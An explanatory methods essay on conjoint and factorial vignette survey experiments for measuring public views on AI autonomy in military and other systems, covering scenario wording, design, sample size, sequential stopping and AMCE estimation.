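# Measuring public preferences about AI autonomy with conjoint and factorial vignette experiments

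## How randomized scenarios are used to measure views on AI autonomy

In conjoint and factorial vignette experiments, researchers describe something to survey respondents, randomly vary several of its features, and use the answers to estimate how much each feature matters. Marketing researchers have used these methods since the 1970s to study products, sociologists to study judgments of fairness, and political scientists to study candidates and immigrants. A smaller body of work applies them to artificial intelligence, most directly to weapons and other military systems. Respondents read descriptions of an AI system that vary in what the system does, to whom, how effective it is, and its autonomy level, meaning how much of a decision it makes without a human approving it or being able to stop it. Effectiveness covers the system's chance of success, its error rate and the harm it does to bystanders.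 Researchers hope to separate people's views of autonomy from their views of the mission, the target and the system's effectiveness.

### What a single poll question mixes together

In a Gallup poll published in 2025, 48% of the Americans who answered opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 39% were in favor. People with different objections could have given the same answer. A pacifist would oppose the weapon just as much if a soldier fired it. Another person might think that no machine should decide to kill anybody, however accurate it is. A third might object to a weapon that hunts people through a city but accept one that shoots down missiles. A fourth might expect the weapon to hit the wrong people, but support it if it had a good record.

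In 2016, while defending his own survey against criticism from Charli Carpenter, the political scientist Michael Horowitz used the pacifist's case to argue that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons. A follow-up question doesn't necessarily help. When Gallup's interviewers asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. So circumstances can outweigh a fair number of people's objections, but those objections could still be any of the four.

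Some questions also combine separate issues. The *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a single item on whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. Of the respondents, 43% answered "definitely" and 23% "probably", but some of them may have been thinking only of surveillance.

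In the simplest randomized design, researchers write two versions of a question that differ in one phrase and give each version to a random half of the sample. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes a survey about immigration in which the two versions differed only in whether the immigrants were "low" or "high" skilled. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must then come from that word. However, each experiment tests only one feature, and people may weigh a feature differently when it is presented alone.

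### A small example

Suppose that researchers want to know what people think of an AI-controlled gun that guards a military base. They choose three attributes, which are the features that will vary, and give each attribute two levels, which are the values it can take. A profile is one complete combination of levels. A respondent might see these two:

| | Gun A | Gun B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | An officer approves each shot | The gun fires on its own |
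| Target | Incoming drones | Armed intruders |
| Errors in testing | 5 shots in 100 hit the wrong target | 1 shot in 100 hits the wrong target |

Three attributes with two levels each make eight possible profiles. For every profile, the survey software in effect tosses a coin for each row.

In a hypothetical survey, 800 people each read one profile and say whether they would accept the gun. About 400 read that the gun fires on its own, and the rest read that an officer approves each shot. Within each group, about half read that the gun fires at drones and half that it fires at intruders, and the errors split in the same way. Because the coin toss is unrelated to who the respondents are, each group also has roughly the same share of pacifists. If 60% of the officer group and 45% of the other group accept the gun, the 15-point gap comes from the wording of the autonomy row, apart from chance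 variation. With real weapons, a gap could have other causes. If the guns that fire on their own happened to be the ones aimed at drones, people's opinions of them might differ because of the target.

In a factorial vignette experiment, respondents would read the same information as a short description of a hypothetical situation, called a vignette. It would describe a gun that guards a base, fires on armed intruders without waiting for an officer, and hit the wrong target with one shot in 100 in tests. Respondents would then rate the vignette, and perhaps a few more like it. In a conjoint experiment, they would see profiles, usually in a table like the one above, and choose between them or rate them, typically several times with new random values. Kantorowicz (2022), in *Using conjoint experiments to study preferences in multidimensional choice contexts*, writes that the usual conjoint design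 has three to eight attributes, two to six levels for each, and five to ten rounds per respondent. Some studies use more attributes and rounds. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, had 503 people compare 15 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, each described by ten attributes.

Conjoint and factorial vignette experiments differ mostly by convention. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, a special issue of a methods journal, say that the two designs have the same basic structure. Presenting the scenarios in tables does not seem to be essential. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, found that 408 students gave similar ratings whether they read running text or tables, although a later experiment in the 2022 special issue supported using tables for conjoint designs.

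What a study can measure depends on what respondents are asked to do with the profiles. Someone who dislikes both guns must still pick one, so a forced choice shows which gun people prefer but not whether they would accept either. Ratings of each gun can show whether people would accept it, so many researchers ask for both a choice and ratings.

### Where the method came from

The factorial survey began in sociology. According to a talk announcement from NYU Shanghai, it traces back to comments Paul Lazarsfeld made on his student Peter Rossi's dissertation, about showing respondents vignettes of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi combined the factorial experiment, in which the experimenter varies several factors at once, with the ordinary social survey. He and his co-authors introduced the approach to the social sciences in 1974. Treischl and Wolbring reviewed 441 publications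 from 1982 to 2018 for the special issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues, and found only a few papers a year up to 2006 and a marked rise after that.

Conjoint analysis has a separate origin. Its name goes back to work on measurement in mathematical psychology in the 1960s, and marketing researchers took up the method after a 1971 article by Green and Rao. Bansak and colleagues explain that it appealed to companies because asking customers about hypothetical cars or hotels on paper was far easier than building prototypes. Respondents often worked through dozens of printed profiles. To analyze the answers, researchers relied on strict assumptions, such as a particular model of how consumers decide or a limit on which features could influence one another's effects.

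In 2014, Hainmueller and colleagues adapted conjoint analysis to measure causal effects. They had a computer generate profiles at random, defined exactly which causal effect the researcher is estimating, and proved that the estimate does not depend on any theory of how respondents make decisions. Their criticism of earlier survey experiments applies closely to studies of autonomous weapons. In one well-known study, researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin in a news article to test the effect of ethnicity. But readers may associate a name and a country with a level of education, a language and a religion, so the researchers could not tell which of these had influenced readers. Hainmueller and colleagues call such treatments "aliased".

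In their own experiment, respondents acted as immigration officials and made five choices, each between two applicants who varied on nine attributes. Having a college degree rather than no formal education raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. Country of origin mostly made little difference when education, language and profession were listed separately. Like the immigrant in the news article, an "autonomous weapon" combines several attributes, and the hope is that a similar experiment can separate their effects.

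Political scientists now treat the design as standard. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) used six published conjoint studies to test whether language models could stand in for human respondents. The models, which were fairly old ones such as GPT-4o, sometimes got the direction of an effect right but estimated its size poorly, and the paper advises against substituting them for people.

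### Three meanings of "separate"

A researcher who says an experiment separated views on autonomy from views on effectiveness could be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

The design varies autonomy and error rate independently, so a profile's autonomy level does not predict its error rate. Random assignment guarantees this, with small exceptions. Chance can leave a small sample unbalanced, and researchers sometimes rule out combinations that would make no sense. Hainmueller and colleagues, for instance, excluded profiles of research scientists with less than two years of college.

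It could also be a claim that reading "the gun fires on its own" leaves respondents' beliefs about everything else unchanged. This condition is called information equivalence, and randomization cannot bring it about. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives an example where it fails. When researchers label a country "a democracy", respondents change their beliefs about where in the world it is. Bansak and colleagues describe a version of the same problem that they call "masking", where respondents connect an attribute in the table with one that the researchers left out.

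If the gun example had no row about errors, the coin tosses would be just as fair, and any gap between the two groups would still be an effect of the words in the autonomy row. But some respondents would assume that a gun without an officer makes more mistakes, so part of the gap would come from fear of mistakes. Restoring the row solves this problem if respondents believe it, but they might still make other assumptions, such as that nobody will answer for a wrong shot or that an enemy could hack the gun. Researchers can add rows to address these assumptions, but at some point respondents stop reading them.

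The remaining claim is that the data support a conclusion about each feature by itself. One obstacle is the large sample this can require. For a study of Polish child benefits, Kantorowicz calculated that a roughly 90% chance of detecting a three-point effect required 1,459 people to judge twelve profiles each, or about 17,500 profiles in total.

The other obstacle is interaction, where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. A larger sample will not remove it. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor rather than a janitor raised support for an applicant with no plans to look for work by 22 points. For an applicant with a job contract, the increase was 7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that respondents were using the profession to guess who would need public benefits. Whatever the reason, the effect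 of profession cannot be described accurately without mentioning job plans. The effect of autonomy might also depend on other attributes. If people mind autonomy a great deal when the gun fires at intruders and hardly at all when it fires at drones, a single average would describe neither case well.

Random assignment guarantees independence in the design, but not the other two. This is easy to forget because the word "separate" correctly describes all three.

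### Two preferences about autonomy

Researchers also have to choose which preference to measure. One is a preference about autonomy with everything else equal, which people would reveal by comparing two guns with the same target, errors and cost, only one of which waits for an officer before firing. The other is a preference about autonomous systems as people expect them to be, which includes whatever respondents believe comes with autonomy, including mistakes. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill would object under both measures, while someone whose only concern is that the gun will hit the wrong targets would object only under the second.

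Existing polls suggest that the principle that humans should decide is hard to separate in practice from doubts about AI's reliability. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 79% say that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% say that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% of them hold both views. These results don't show how many would keep the principle if they no longer doubted AI's reliability.

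Pollsters at Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to an everything-else-equal question when they asked Americans whom or what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Most (81%) wanted AI and a human together, while 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. This may reflect an attachment to human involvement for its own sake, but respondents could also reasonably expect a doctor and an AI together to catch more than the AI alone, which would be a preference for accuracy. The question didn't specify how accurate the two would be together.

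Which preference a study should measure depends on how the answer will be used. A legislature deciding whether to require human approval even for systems that have passed every accuracy test needs to know what people think of autonomy when accuracy is held equal. A defense ministry that wants to predict the reaction to a deployment needs to know what people think of autonomy given their own assumptions about accuracy, since the public will react based on those assumptions. This second preference is also more likely to change as systems acquire a track record, and the word "yet" in ITIF's question allows for this.

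The standard conjoint design tends to measure what people prefer when everything else is equal. It deliberately removes the real-world correlations between features, so respondents are as likely to see an unsupervised gun with a low error rate as one with a high error rate, regardless of which they would expect. Researchers who want to measure preferences that include people's expectations may do better to leave out the error rate and let respondents make their own assumptions about it.

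## Writing scenarios in which autonomy, mission, target and effectiveness vary separately

To measure what people think of autonomy itself, researchers need descriptions of systems that differ only in autonomy. Most ordinary descriptions of an autonomous system are unsuitable because they also suggest how advanced the system is, what job it does or how well it performs.

### Turning autonomy into levels

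It helps to ask who selects the target, whether a human must approve the action, and whether a human can stop it. One AI system might identify a truck as the enemy's and wait for an officer's permission to fire. Another might identify the truck in the same way but fire after a minute unless the officer calls it off. People might describe either system as "semi-autonomous", but only the second would fire if the officer didn't respond.

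Specialists often use the phrase "human in the loop" but disagree on what it means, and respondents who have never seen it will have to guess. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a human in the loop keeps primary authority over the decision. An officer who orders a strike on a convoy and leaves the AI to pick the trucks has primary authority but does not approve each decision, so only the 2025 definition clearly fits.

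Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, ran a conjoint experiment on five applications of AI, from self-driving cars to armed drones. The highest level on their autonomy scale was a system with "no human in the loop", the middle level was "mixed-initiative", with an "on-/off switch between human and machine", and the lowest was "Manual (no autonomy)". They used "mixed-initiative" to mean that control can pass back and forth between human and machine. But an on/off switch could just as well be an emergency stop, and respondents can't tell from the label who controls it.

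"Manual" is more of a problem because Kreps and colleagues used it to mean human control without any help from a machine, but introduced every scenario as an application of AI-enabled technology and gave each one a precision level, such as a model that is "correct 90% of the time". Respondents rating a manual, AI-enabled drone had to work out what the AI was for. Some might have pictured a human pilot with an AI-assisted camera, and others a drone with its AI turned off. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used the same scale with senior US military officers, who trusted manual systems less than mixed ones. They may have valued the machine's help, or the label may have confused them.

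In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues described the AI's purpose as either enhancing human judgment or substituting for it. This contrast is easier to follow, but "enhancing" implies that judgment improves, which is partly a statement about effectiveness.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) has the clearest published wording for levels of AI autonomy. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers compared hiring systems that each used one of three decision processes: "AI suggests, human decides", "AI screens applicants first, human decides" or "AI decides alone". Respondents can understand these without technical vocabulary. A separate row gave the share of qualified applicants whom the whole system wrongly rejects, so a 10% error rate meant the same thing whether or not a human took part.

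When the AI screens applicants first, it rejects some people before any human sees their applications. This difference is easy to miss because the label ends in "human decides", as does "AI suggests, human decides". Respondents preferred the version without screening by only 3 percentage points, perhaps partly because the labels are so similar. Wang and colleagues also varied whether a rejected applicant could ask for a human review. Some profiles therefore combined "AI decides alone" with human review on request, which partly contradicts the label.

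Researchers can also change the AI's task by accident when they change its autonomy. In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios for a planned experiment on facial surgery. In order of increasing autonomy, the AI highlights structures on a scan, proposes three surgical plans, simulates the patient's future face, or draws up a complete plan. They describe the clinical task as constant in their introduction, but acknowledge in their methods section that the AI's job changes along with the surgeon's role. To limit this problem, they give the same amount of technical detail in every scenario, state at the end of each how the final plan is reached, and ask respondents both how much control the AI has and how sophisticated it seems. It would be simpler to have the AI draw up a plan in all four scenarios and vary only what the surgeon does with it.

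Another problem is that, in their most autonomous scenario, the surgeon reviews the AI's plan but rarely modifies it. A patient could conclude that the surgeon is careless or that the plans are excellent, so a sentence meant to describe autonomy also suggests how effective the AI is.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on AI regulation, follows a sensible rule for labels, which is to keep them parallel in form, similar in length and neutral in tone. Applied to a military system, the rule might produce these levels:

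| Level | Wording | Needs approval? | Can an officer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves each action | The AI system selects the target. It acts only if an officer approves. | Yes | Yes |
| Human can veto | The AI system selects the target. It acts without approval, but an officer can stop it. | No | Yes |
| System acts alone | The AI system selects the target. It acts without approval, and an officer cannot stop it. | No | No |

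The AI selects the target at every level. Moving down one row removes the need for approval, and the next row removes the veto, so each step changes only one thing. The last sentence would end more naturally with "Nobody can stop it", but that might remind people of films about runaway robots.

These levels leave out one real arrangement, in which an officer must approve the action but cannot call it off afterwards, as with a missile that has no abort command. Researchers who want to cover that case could make approval and veto separate attributes. They could also make target selection a separate attribute if they want to know whether people mind an AI choosing the target even when an officer approves the shot.

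### An invented design

The design below is an invention for the purpose of illustration, and nobody has fielded it. Respondents would first read that their country's armed forces are fighting abroad and are considering an AI system for a particular mission. They would then see profiles that combine these features:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Human approves each action; human can veto; system acts alone |
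| Mission | Locate the target and report its position; disable its equipment; carry out a lethal strike on it |
| Target | A unit of another country's army; a group of insurgents |
| Wrongful identifications | 2, 10 or 20 in 100 |
| Chance of success | 60% or 90% |

The levels combine into 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 profiles. The survey software would draw each attribute's level at random, independently of the others.

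The scenario should give the error rate for the human and machine together, for example, "In field tests run in this way, 10 of every 100 final identifications were wrong." If the rate described the AI alone, respondents could reasonably expect an officer with approval power to catch some of the mistakes, and would then assume fewer errors at the approval level than at the others.

The chance of success can also contradict the error rate. A system that identifies the wrong target 20 times in 100 cannot succeed 90% of the time if success requires the right target. This contradiction would affect 18 of the 108 profiles, but it disappears if success is conditional, as in "When it had the right target, it completed the mission 90% of the time." Kreps and colleagues similarly treated "10% false positives" as equivalent to being correct 90% of the time. A system can also be wrong by missing a real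 target, so errors and success need separate rows.

The seriousness of an error depends on the mission, however the scenario is worded. A wrong identification leads to a bad report when the mission is to locate a target, but may kill a bystander when the mission is a lethal strike. Researchers should expect the error rate to matter more for strikes and plan to measure that difference.

A finding that autonomy matters more or less than errors is always relative to the range of error rates that respondents saw. Kreps and colleagues used accuracy rates of 99%, 90% and 85%, while Wang and colleagues used wrongful rejection rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the invented design, errors range from 2 to 20 in 100, and a range from 2 to 5 would almost certainly make them look less important.

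### Combinations that make little sense

Independent randomization produces some odd profiles. *Odd profiles in conjoint experimental designs* distinguishes atypical combinations, which are merely unusual, from nonsensical ones, which are generally unrealistic, and uses eye-tracking to examine how odd profiles affect respondents' information search and choices. Respondents who see such profiles may stop taking the survey seriously. They may also invent a story to make sense of a profile, and the researcher then no longer knows what they are judging.

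Lushenko acknowledges that his design could produce such profiles, for example an AI that relays communications and causes civilian deaths. He defends them by arguing that military planners also face uncertainty and missing information. This defense seems weak, because readers of such a profile are less uncertain about the outcome than about how it came about. One officer might suppose that the relay passed on the wrong coordinates, and another might ignore the deaths.

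Rewriting a contradictory scenario is usually better than excluding it. A conditional success rate removes one contradiction from the invented design, and dropping the label "manual" would remove another from the description of the AI-enabled drone. Excluding combinations makes sense when they remain impossible after rewriting. Excluding those that are only unlikely is more tempting and more harmful.

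Suppose the researchers decide that no army would let a system act alone if 20 in 100 of its identifications were wrong, and remove the 12 profiles with that combination. The remaining profiles in which the system acts alone average 6 wrong identifications in 100, compared with almost 11 at the other two autonomy levels. A simple comparison of averages would then attribute the effect of a lower error rate to autonomy, which the experiment was meant to prevent.

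Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain that after such exclusions the simplest regression may no longer give the right average effect. Researchers have to use a larger model that accounts for the restricted attributes and then average the comparisons with weights taken from the design. Even with this correction, researchers in the example would compare autonomy levels only at 2 and 10 errors in 100, so they would learn nothing about how people judge an unsupervised system that makes many mistakes, which may worry people most.

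Some restrictions do little harm. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the software never paired two identical proposals. With three attributes of two levels each, this rule lowered the chance that the two proposals matched on a given attribute from 50% to about 43%, but every level still appeared half the time.

### Ratings, choices and the number of profiles

A forced choice works poorly when the mission varies. If one system locates insurgents and the other kills soldiers, respondents have to choose between missions as well as systems. For the invented design, it would be better to ask about each profile separately: "Should the armed forces be allowed to use this system for this mission?" Researchers who prefer pairs could give both systems the same mission and target.

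The type of question seems to have little effect on how features rank. Wang and colleagues asked for both a choice and an acceptability rating. The effects went in the same directions and ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order).

Researchers must also decide whether to show each person one profile or many. Showing each person ten profiles yields ten times as many answers for nearly the same recruitment cost, and it allows researchers to compare the same person's answers across profiles. But people who see the autonomy row change repeatedly may guess what the study is about and exaggerate their reactions. Dina and colleagues expect this risk in their design, where everyone reads all four surgical scenarios. They will use four orders, chosen so that each scenario appears once in each position and directly follows each of the others once.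 This balances the effects of fatigue and of the preceding scenario, but it does not stop people from noticing the pattern. If order turns out to matter a great deal, they recommend a further study with one scenario per person.

A simpler check is to analyze only the first profile each person saw, when they had nothing to compare it with. If autonomy has a much smaller effect there than in later profiles, repetition is probably inflating the estimate.

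*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) notes that when profiles are shown as tables, respondents may judge each row in isolation instead of forming an impression of the whole, or look at one or two striking rows and ignore the rest. Brauner's survey software can instead have a language model write a short scenario for each profile, or have an image model draw one. Both options carry risks in studies of autonomy. A picture can hardly show that an officer has a veto, and it might make the machine look menacing. A language model that writes 108 scenarios may describe some systems more warmly than others.

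Prose from a fixed template avoids this problem. One profile from the invented design would read: "The AI system selects a target from a group of insurgents and disables its equipment. It acts without approval, but an officer can stop it. In field tests run in this way, 10 of every 100 final identifications were wrong. When it had the right target, it completed the mission 90% of the time." Putting the same sentences in a table would make profiles easier to compare, but the earlier finding that students gave similar ratings to text and tables suggests that either format would work.

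### How much respondents will read

Every row that researchers add to rule out an assumption gives respondents more to read. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) call this the trade-off between masking and satisficing (taking shortcuts to save effort). The trade-off is hard to study because an extra row can change an effect either by tiring respondents or by telling them something relevant.

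They got around this by first asking people to guess missing attributes from the ones in the table. For example, if a candidate's party did not help people guess which president the candidate was related to, adding the relative should not change what party means to them, and any fall in the effect of party would come from the extra reading. In the main experiment, respondents chose between candidates for the US Senate who had four important attributes and up to 35 filler attributes of this kind. Sharing a respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 20 percentage points with no fillers, and the effect never fell below about 15 points as fillers were added.

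Fillers that people cared about weakened the measured effects of other attributes more. In a parallel experiment on hotel rooms, an ocean view raised a room's chance of being chosen by 17.5 percentage points with no fillers, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. Some decline is natural in a forced choice even if people read everything, because the added features also influence which room they choose. But ratings of the rooms showed very similar results, so this cannot be the whole explanation. In a study of autonomous weapons, a long table can therefore make autonomy look less important without any change in people's views.

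The number of rounds seems less of a constraint. When American online respondents compared 30 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, the effect of a candidate's party was about 26 points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the last.

Brauner is more cautious and limits his software to six attributes, citing practical guidance that fatigue rises sharply beyond that number. The experiments by Bansak and colleagues are stronger evidence than this guidance, but their respondents judged politicians and hotel rooms. Most people have less practice at judging the error rates of military robots, so the limit may well be lower. The invented design has five attributes and ten profiles, which is within both limits.

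### How many respondents the design needs

Suppose that respondents answer yes or no to each profile, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two autonomy levels. The number of profiles needed at each level is approximately

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the answers are yes, which is the least favorable case. The 2 accounts for the chance error in each of the two averages being compared. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three autonomy levels require about 4,700 profiles, or 470 respondents with ten profiles each.

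Estimating an interaction requires a far larger sample. Suppose that removing the need for approval lowers support by 5 points when the mission is to locate a target and by 10 points when it is a lethal strike. The difference between these effects is again 5 points, but estimating it involves four averages, one for each combination of two autonomy levels and two missions. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so each combination needs about 3,140 profiles. The design has nine combinations of autonomy and mission, so it needs roughly 28,000 profiles, or 2,800 respondents. If the difference were only 2.5 points, the study would need four times as many respondents, or more than 11,000.

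These figures don't account for clustering, the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other. Molitor and colleagues note that treating such answers as independent generally understates the uncertainty, so researchers should plan for a larger sample and cluster standard errors by respondent. They also cite a review in which the middle half of conjoint studies had between 3,000 and 11,000 choice tasks. Showing the ten profiles as five pairs to 2,800 respondents would still require 14,000 tasks. Many studies large enough to detect an average effect of autonomy would therefore be too small to show whether that effect depends on the mission.

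### Stopping when the answer is clear

Researchers who recruit online can check results as they come in, but stopping as soon as an effect becomes significant produces many false findings with ordinary tests. Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment in which no attribute had any effect, and tested one effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the effect was significant at some point under the ordinary test, although the test's nominal error rate was 5%.

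Their alternative is anytime-valid inference, which remains reliable however often researchers check the results. It converts the usual test statistic into a running score of the evidence against the claim that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. Researchers can therefore stop collecting data the first time the score reaches 20. The guarantee is approximate and improves with sample size, but the rate of false findings stayed below 5% in the simulations.

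For moderate effects and sample sizes, the simulated studies often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and they frequently saved more than 25% of the planned sample on average. When the true effect was two to three times as large as the researchers had planned for, the average saving was between 65% and 80%.

In exchange, the method requires stronger evidence. Researchers must choose in advance the sample size for which they tune it, and at that size an estimate has to be about 3 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test. If they kept 470 respondents as the maximum for the invented design, they would detect a 5-point effect noticeably less than 80% of the time. They would do better to set a higher maximum and expect to stop before reaching it.

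Molitor and colleagues also applied the method to an existing experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. The effect of an applicant's reason for migrating became clear after about 400 respondents, and the effect of coming from Syria after about 5,800. With the full sample, 20 of the 27 effects were distinguishable from zero, compared with 24 under ordinary methods.

Some effects become clear much sooner than others, so in the invented design, a stopping rule based only on the average effect of autonomy might end the study long before researchers could tell whether autonomy matters more in a lethal strike. To find out, they should base the rule on that interaction or keep recruiting until they have estimated it to a precision set in advance.

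## Calculating the effect of autonomy and what people would trade for it

Researchers estimate the effect of autonomy by showing respondents randomly drawn profiles, averaging the answers at each autonomy level, and comparing the averages. The result depends on which missions the profiles described and how often each came up. It can also point in the opposite direction from what most respondents prefer.

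### Marginal means and the AMCE

Suppose that researchers field a smaller version of the invented design, with two autonomy levels and two missions, and ask whether the armed forces should be allowed to use each system. The shares of respondents who say yes might be:

| Mission | Human approves each action | System acts alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the target | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
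| Carry out a lethal strike | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.20 |

Letting the system act alone lowers support by 4 percentage points when it locates a target and by 20 points when it carries out a strike. The interaction between autonomy and mission is the difference between these two effects: −0.20 − (−0.04) = −0.16.

A marginal mean is the average support for all profiles that contain a given level. If the software draws the two missions equally often, the marginal mean is 0.60 for systems that need approval and 0.48 for systems that act alone. The average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues defined in 2014, is the average change in support when one attribute changes level, averaged over the study's distribution of the other attributes. The AMCE of changing from needing approval to acting alone is 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12.

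For any number of attributes, the formulas are:

M(a) = Σ p(z) × S(a, z)

AMCE = Σ p(z) × [S(a₁, z) − S(a₀, z)] = M(a₁) − M(a₀)

M(a) is the marginal mean of autonomy level a, and the AMCE is for a change from level a₀ to level a₁. The letter z stands for one combination of all the other attributes, S(a, z) is average support for the profile with autonomy level a and combination z, and p(z) is the share of profiles with that combination. The symbol Σ means the sum over all combinations. Since z is the same on both sides of the minus sign, each comparison is between two systems that differ only in autonomy.

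Researchers average over z because they have too few answers to study profiles one by one. In the full invented design, 470 people judging ten profiles each would give only about 44 answers for each of the 108 profiles. A comparison between two profiles would have a standard error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect in the example.

It helps to report marginal means along with the AMCE. An AMCE of −0.12 could be a fall from 0.60 to 0.48, which turns a majority into a minority, or a fall from 0.95 to 0.83, which leaves a large majority in favor.

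In a forced choice, S also averages over the other profile. The AMCE is then the change in a system's chance of being chosen over a randomly drawn alternative, which may also act alone. This differs from how often people choose approval over autonomy when the two are compared directly. Suppose that people pick the system with human approval 70% of the time when the two systems differ in autonomy. If the two levels are drawn evenly, half of all pairs don't differ, and in those pairs each system is chosen half the time on average. The marginal means are therefore 0.60 and 0.40, and the AMCE is −0.20, even though the direct comparison splits 70 to 30.

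### Estimating the effects by regression

Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs together with a linear regression that predicts the answers from the attribute levels. For each attribute, they choose a reference level, such as human approval, and give every other level an indicator that equals 1 when a profile has that level and 0 otherwise. Each indicator's coefficient is the estimated AMCE of that level relative to the reference. To compare two levels other than the reference, researchers subtract one coefficient from the other.

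For the example above, with the missions equally common, the result is:

Support = 0.70 − 0.12 × (acts alone) − 0.20 × (lethal strike)

This equation's predictions are off by 4 points for all four profiles. For example, it gives 0.70 for a system that locates targets with human approval, when the true figure is 0.66. The −0.12 is still the correct AMCE. As Molitor and colleagues explain, independent randomization guarantees this even when attributes interact. The guarantee requires that answers don't depend on earlier profiles or on a profile's position on the screen.

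To estimate the interaction, researchers add an indicator for profiles that have both features:

Support = 0.66 − 0.04 × (acts alone) − 0.12 × (lethal strike) − 0.16 × (both)

All four predictions are now exact, but the coefficient on "acts alone" has become the effect of autonomy only for missions to locate a target. Anyone who mistook it for the average effect would conclude that people barely mind autonomy.

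To cluster the standard errors by respondent, researchers combine all of a person's prediction errors before squaring them, which treats the person as the independent unit of evidence. For an attribute with two evenly drawn levels and yes-or-no answers, the standard error is roughly:

SE² = 1 / (N × m) + (1 − 1/m) × V / N

N is the number of respondents, m is the number of profiles each person judges, and V is the variance of the autonomy effect across people. An ordinary standard error includes only the first term. With 1,000 people, ten profiles each, and individual effects that typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the ordinary standard error is 0.010 and the clustered standard error is about 0.012.

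The estimated effect of autonomy is more uncertain when people differ in how much they mind autonomy itself. Showing each person more profiles won't reduce this source of uncertainty, so beyond a certain point a study needs more people. A pacifist who rejects all ten profiles adds little to it, because the autonomy levels are assigned at random and are therefore unrelated to that person's general attitude.

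### The mix of profiles

The AMCE of −0.12 depends on drawing the two missions equally often, a choice researchers can easily make without noticing. If only one system in ten carried out strikes and respondents' opinions stayed the same, the AMCE would be 0.9 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.056, which is less than half as large.

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) distinguishes the uniform AMCE, which weights all profiles equally, from the population AMCE, which weights them by how often they occur in the mix the researcher wants to study. In a simple case like this one, the gap between the two is the interaction multiplied by the change in the mix, so there is no gap without an interaction. Here the share of strikes falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the gap is −0.16 × (−0.4) = 0.064, and the population AMCE is −0.12 + 0.064 = −0.056.

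Few researchers explain their choice of mix. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used the uniform distribution and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice.

Their reanalysis of an experiment by Ono and Burden shows how much this can matter. In the experiment, 1,583 people chose between imaginary politicians with 13 randomly drawn attributes. Two-thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, but of the 296 actual Republican legislators in the comparison data, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. Under the uniform distribution, being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the profiles the characteristics of real legislators, being a woman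 lowered a Republican candidate's chance by about 2 points and raised a Democratic candidate's by 5.7 points. The last two estimates come from simulations based on a model of the original answers, so unlike the uniform estimate, they depend on that model.

The same change of mix made little difference for presidential candidates, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes. For Democratic candidates for Congress, many small interactions added up to the change, and party accounted for less than a fifth of it. Researchers studying military AI who adjusted the mix of missions but not the mix of targets or error rates might therefore correct only part of the problem.

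The right mix is harder to determine for military AI. Legislators have public voting records, while armed forces keep many details of their systems secret, and some of the systems that worry people don't exist yet. De la Cuesta and colleagues allow for hypothetical mixes as well as real ones, so researchers could base the mix on the policy in question. For a treaty that covered only lethal strikes, they would use the effect among strikes, −0.20. If researchers publish the effect for each mission, readers can apply whatever mix they think is right.

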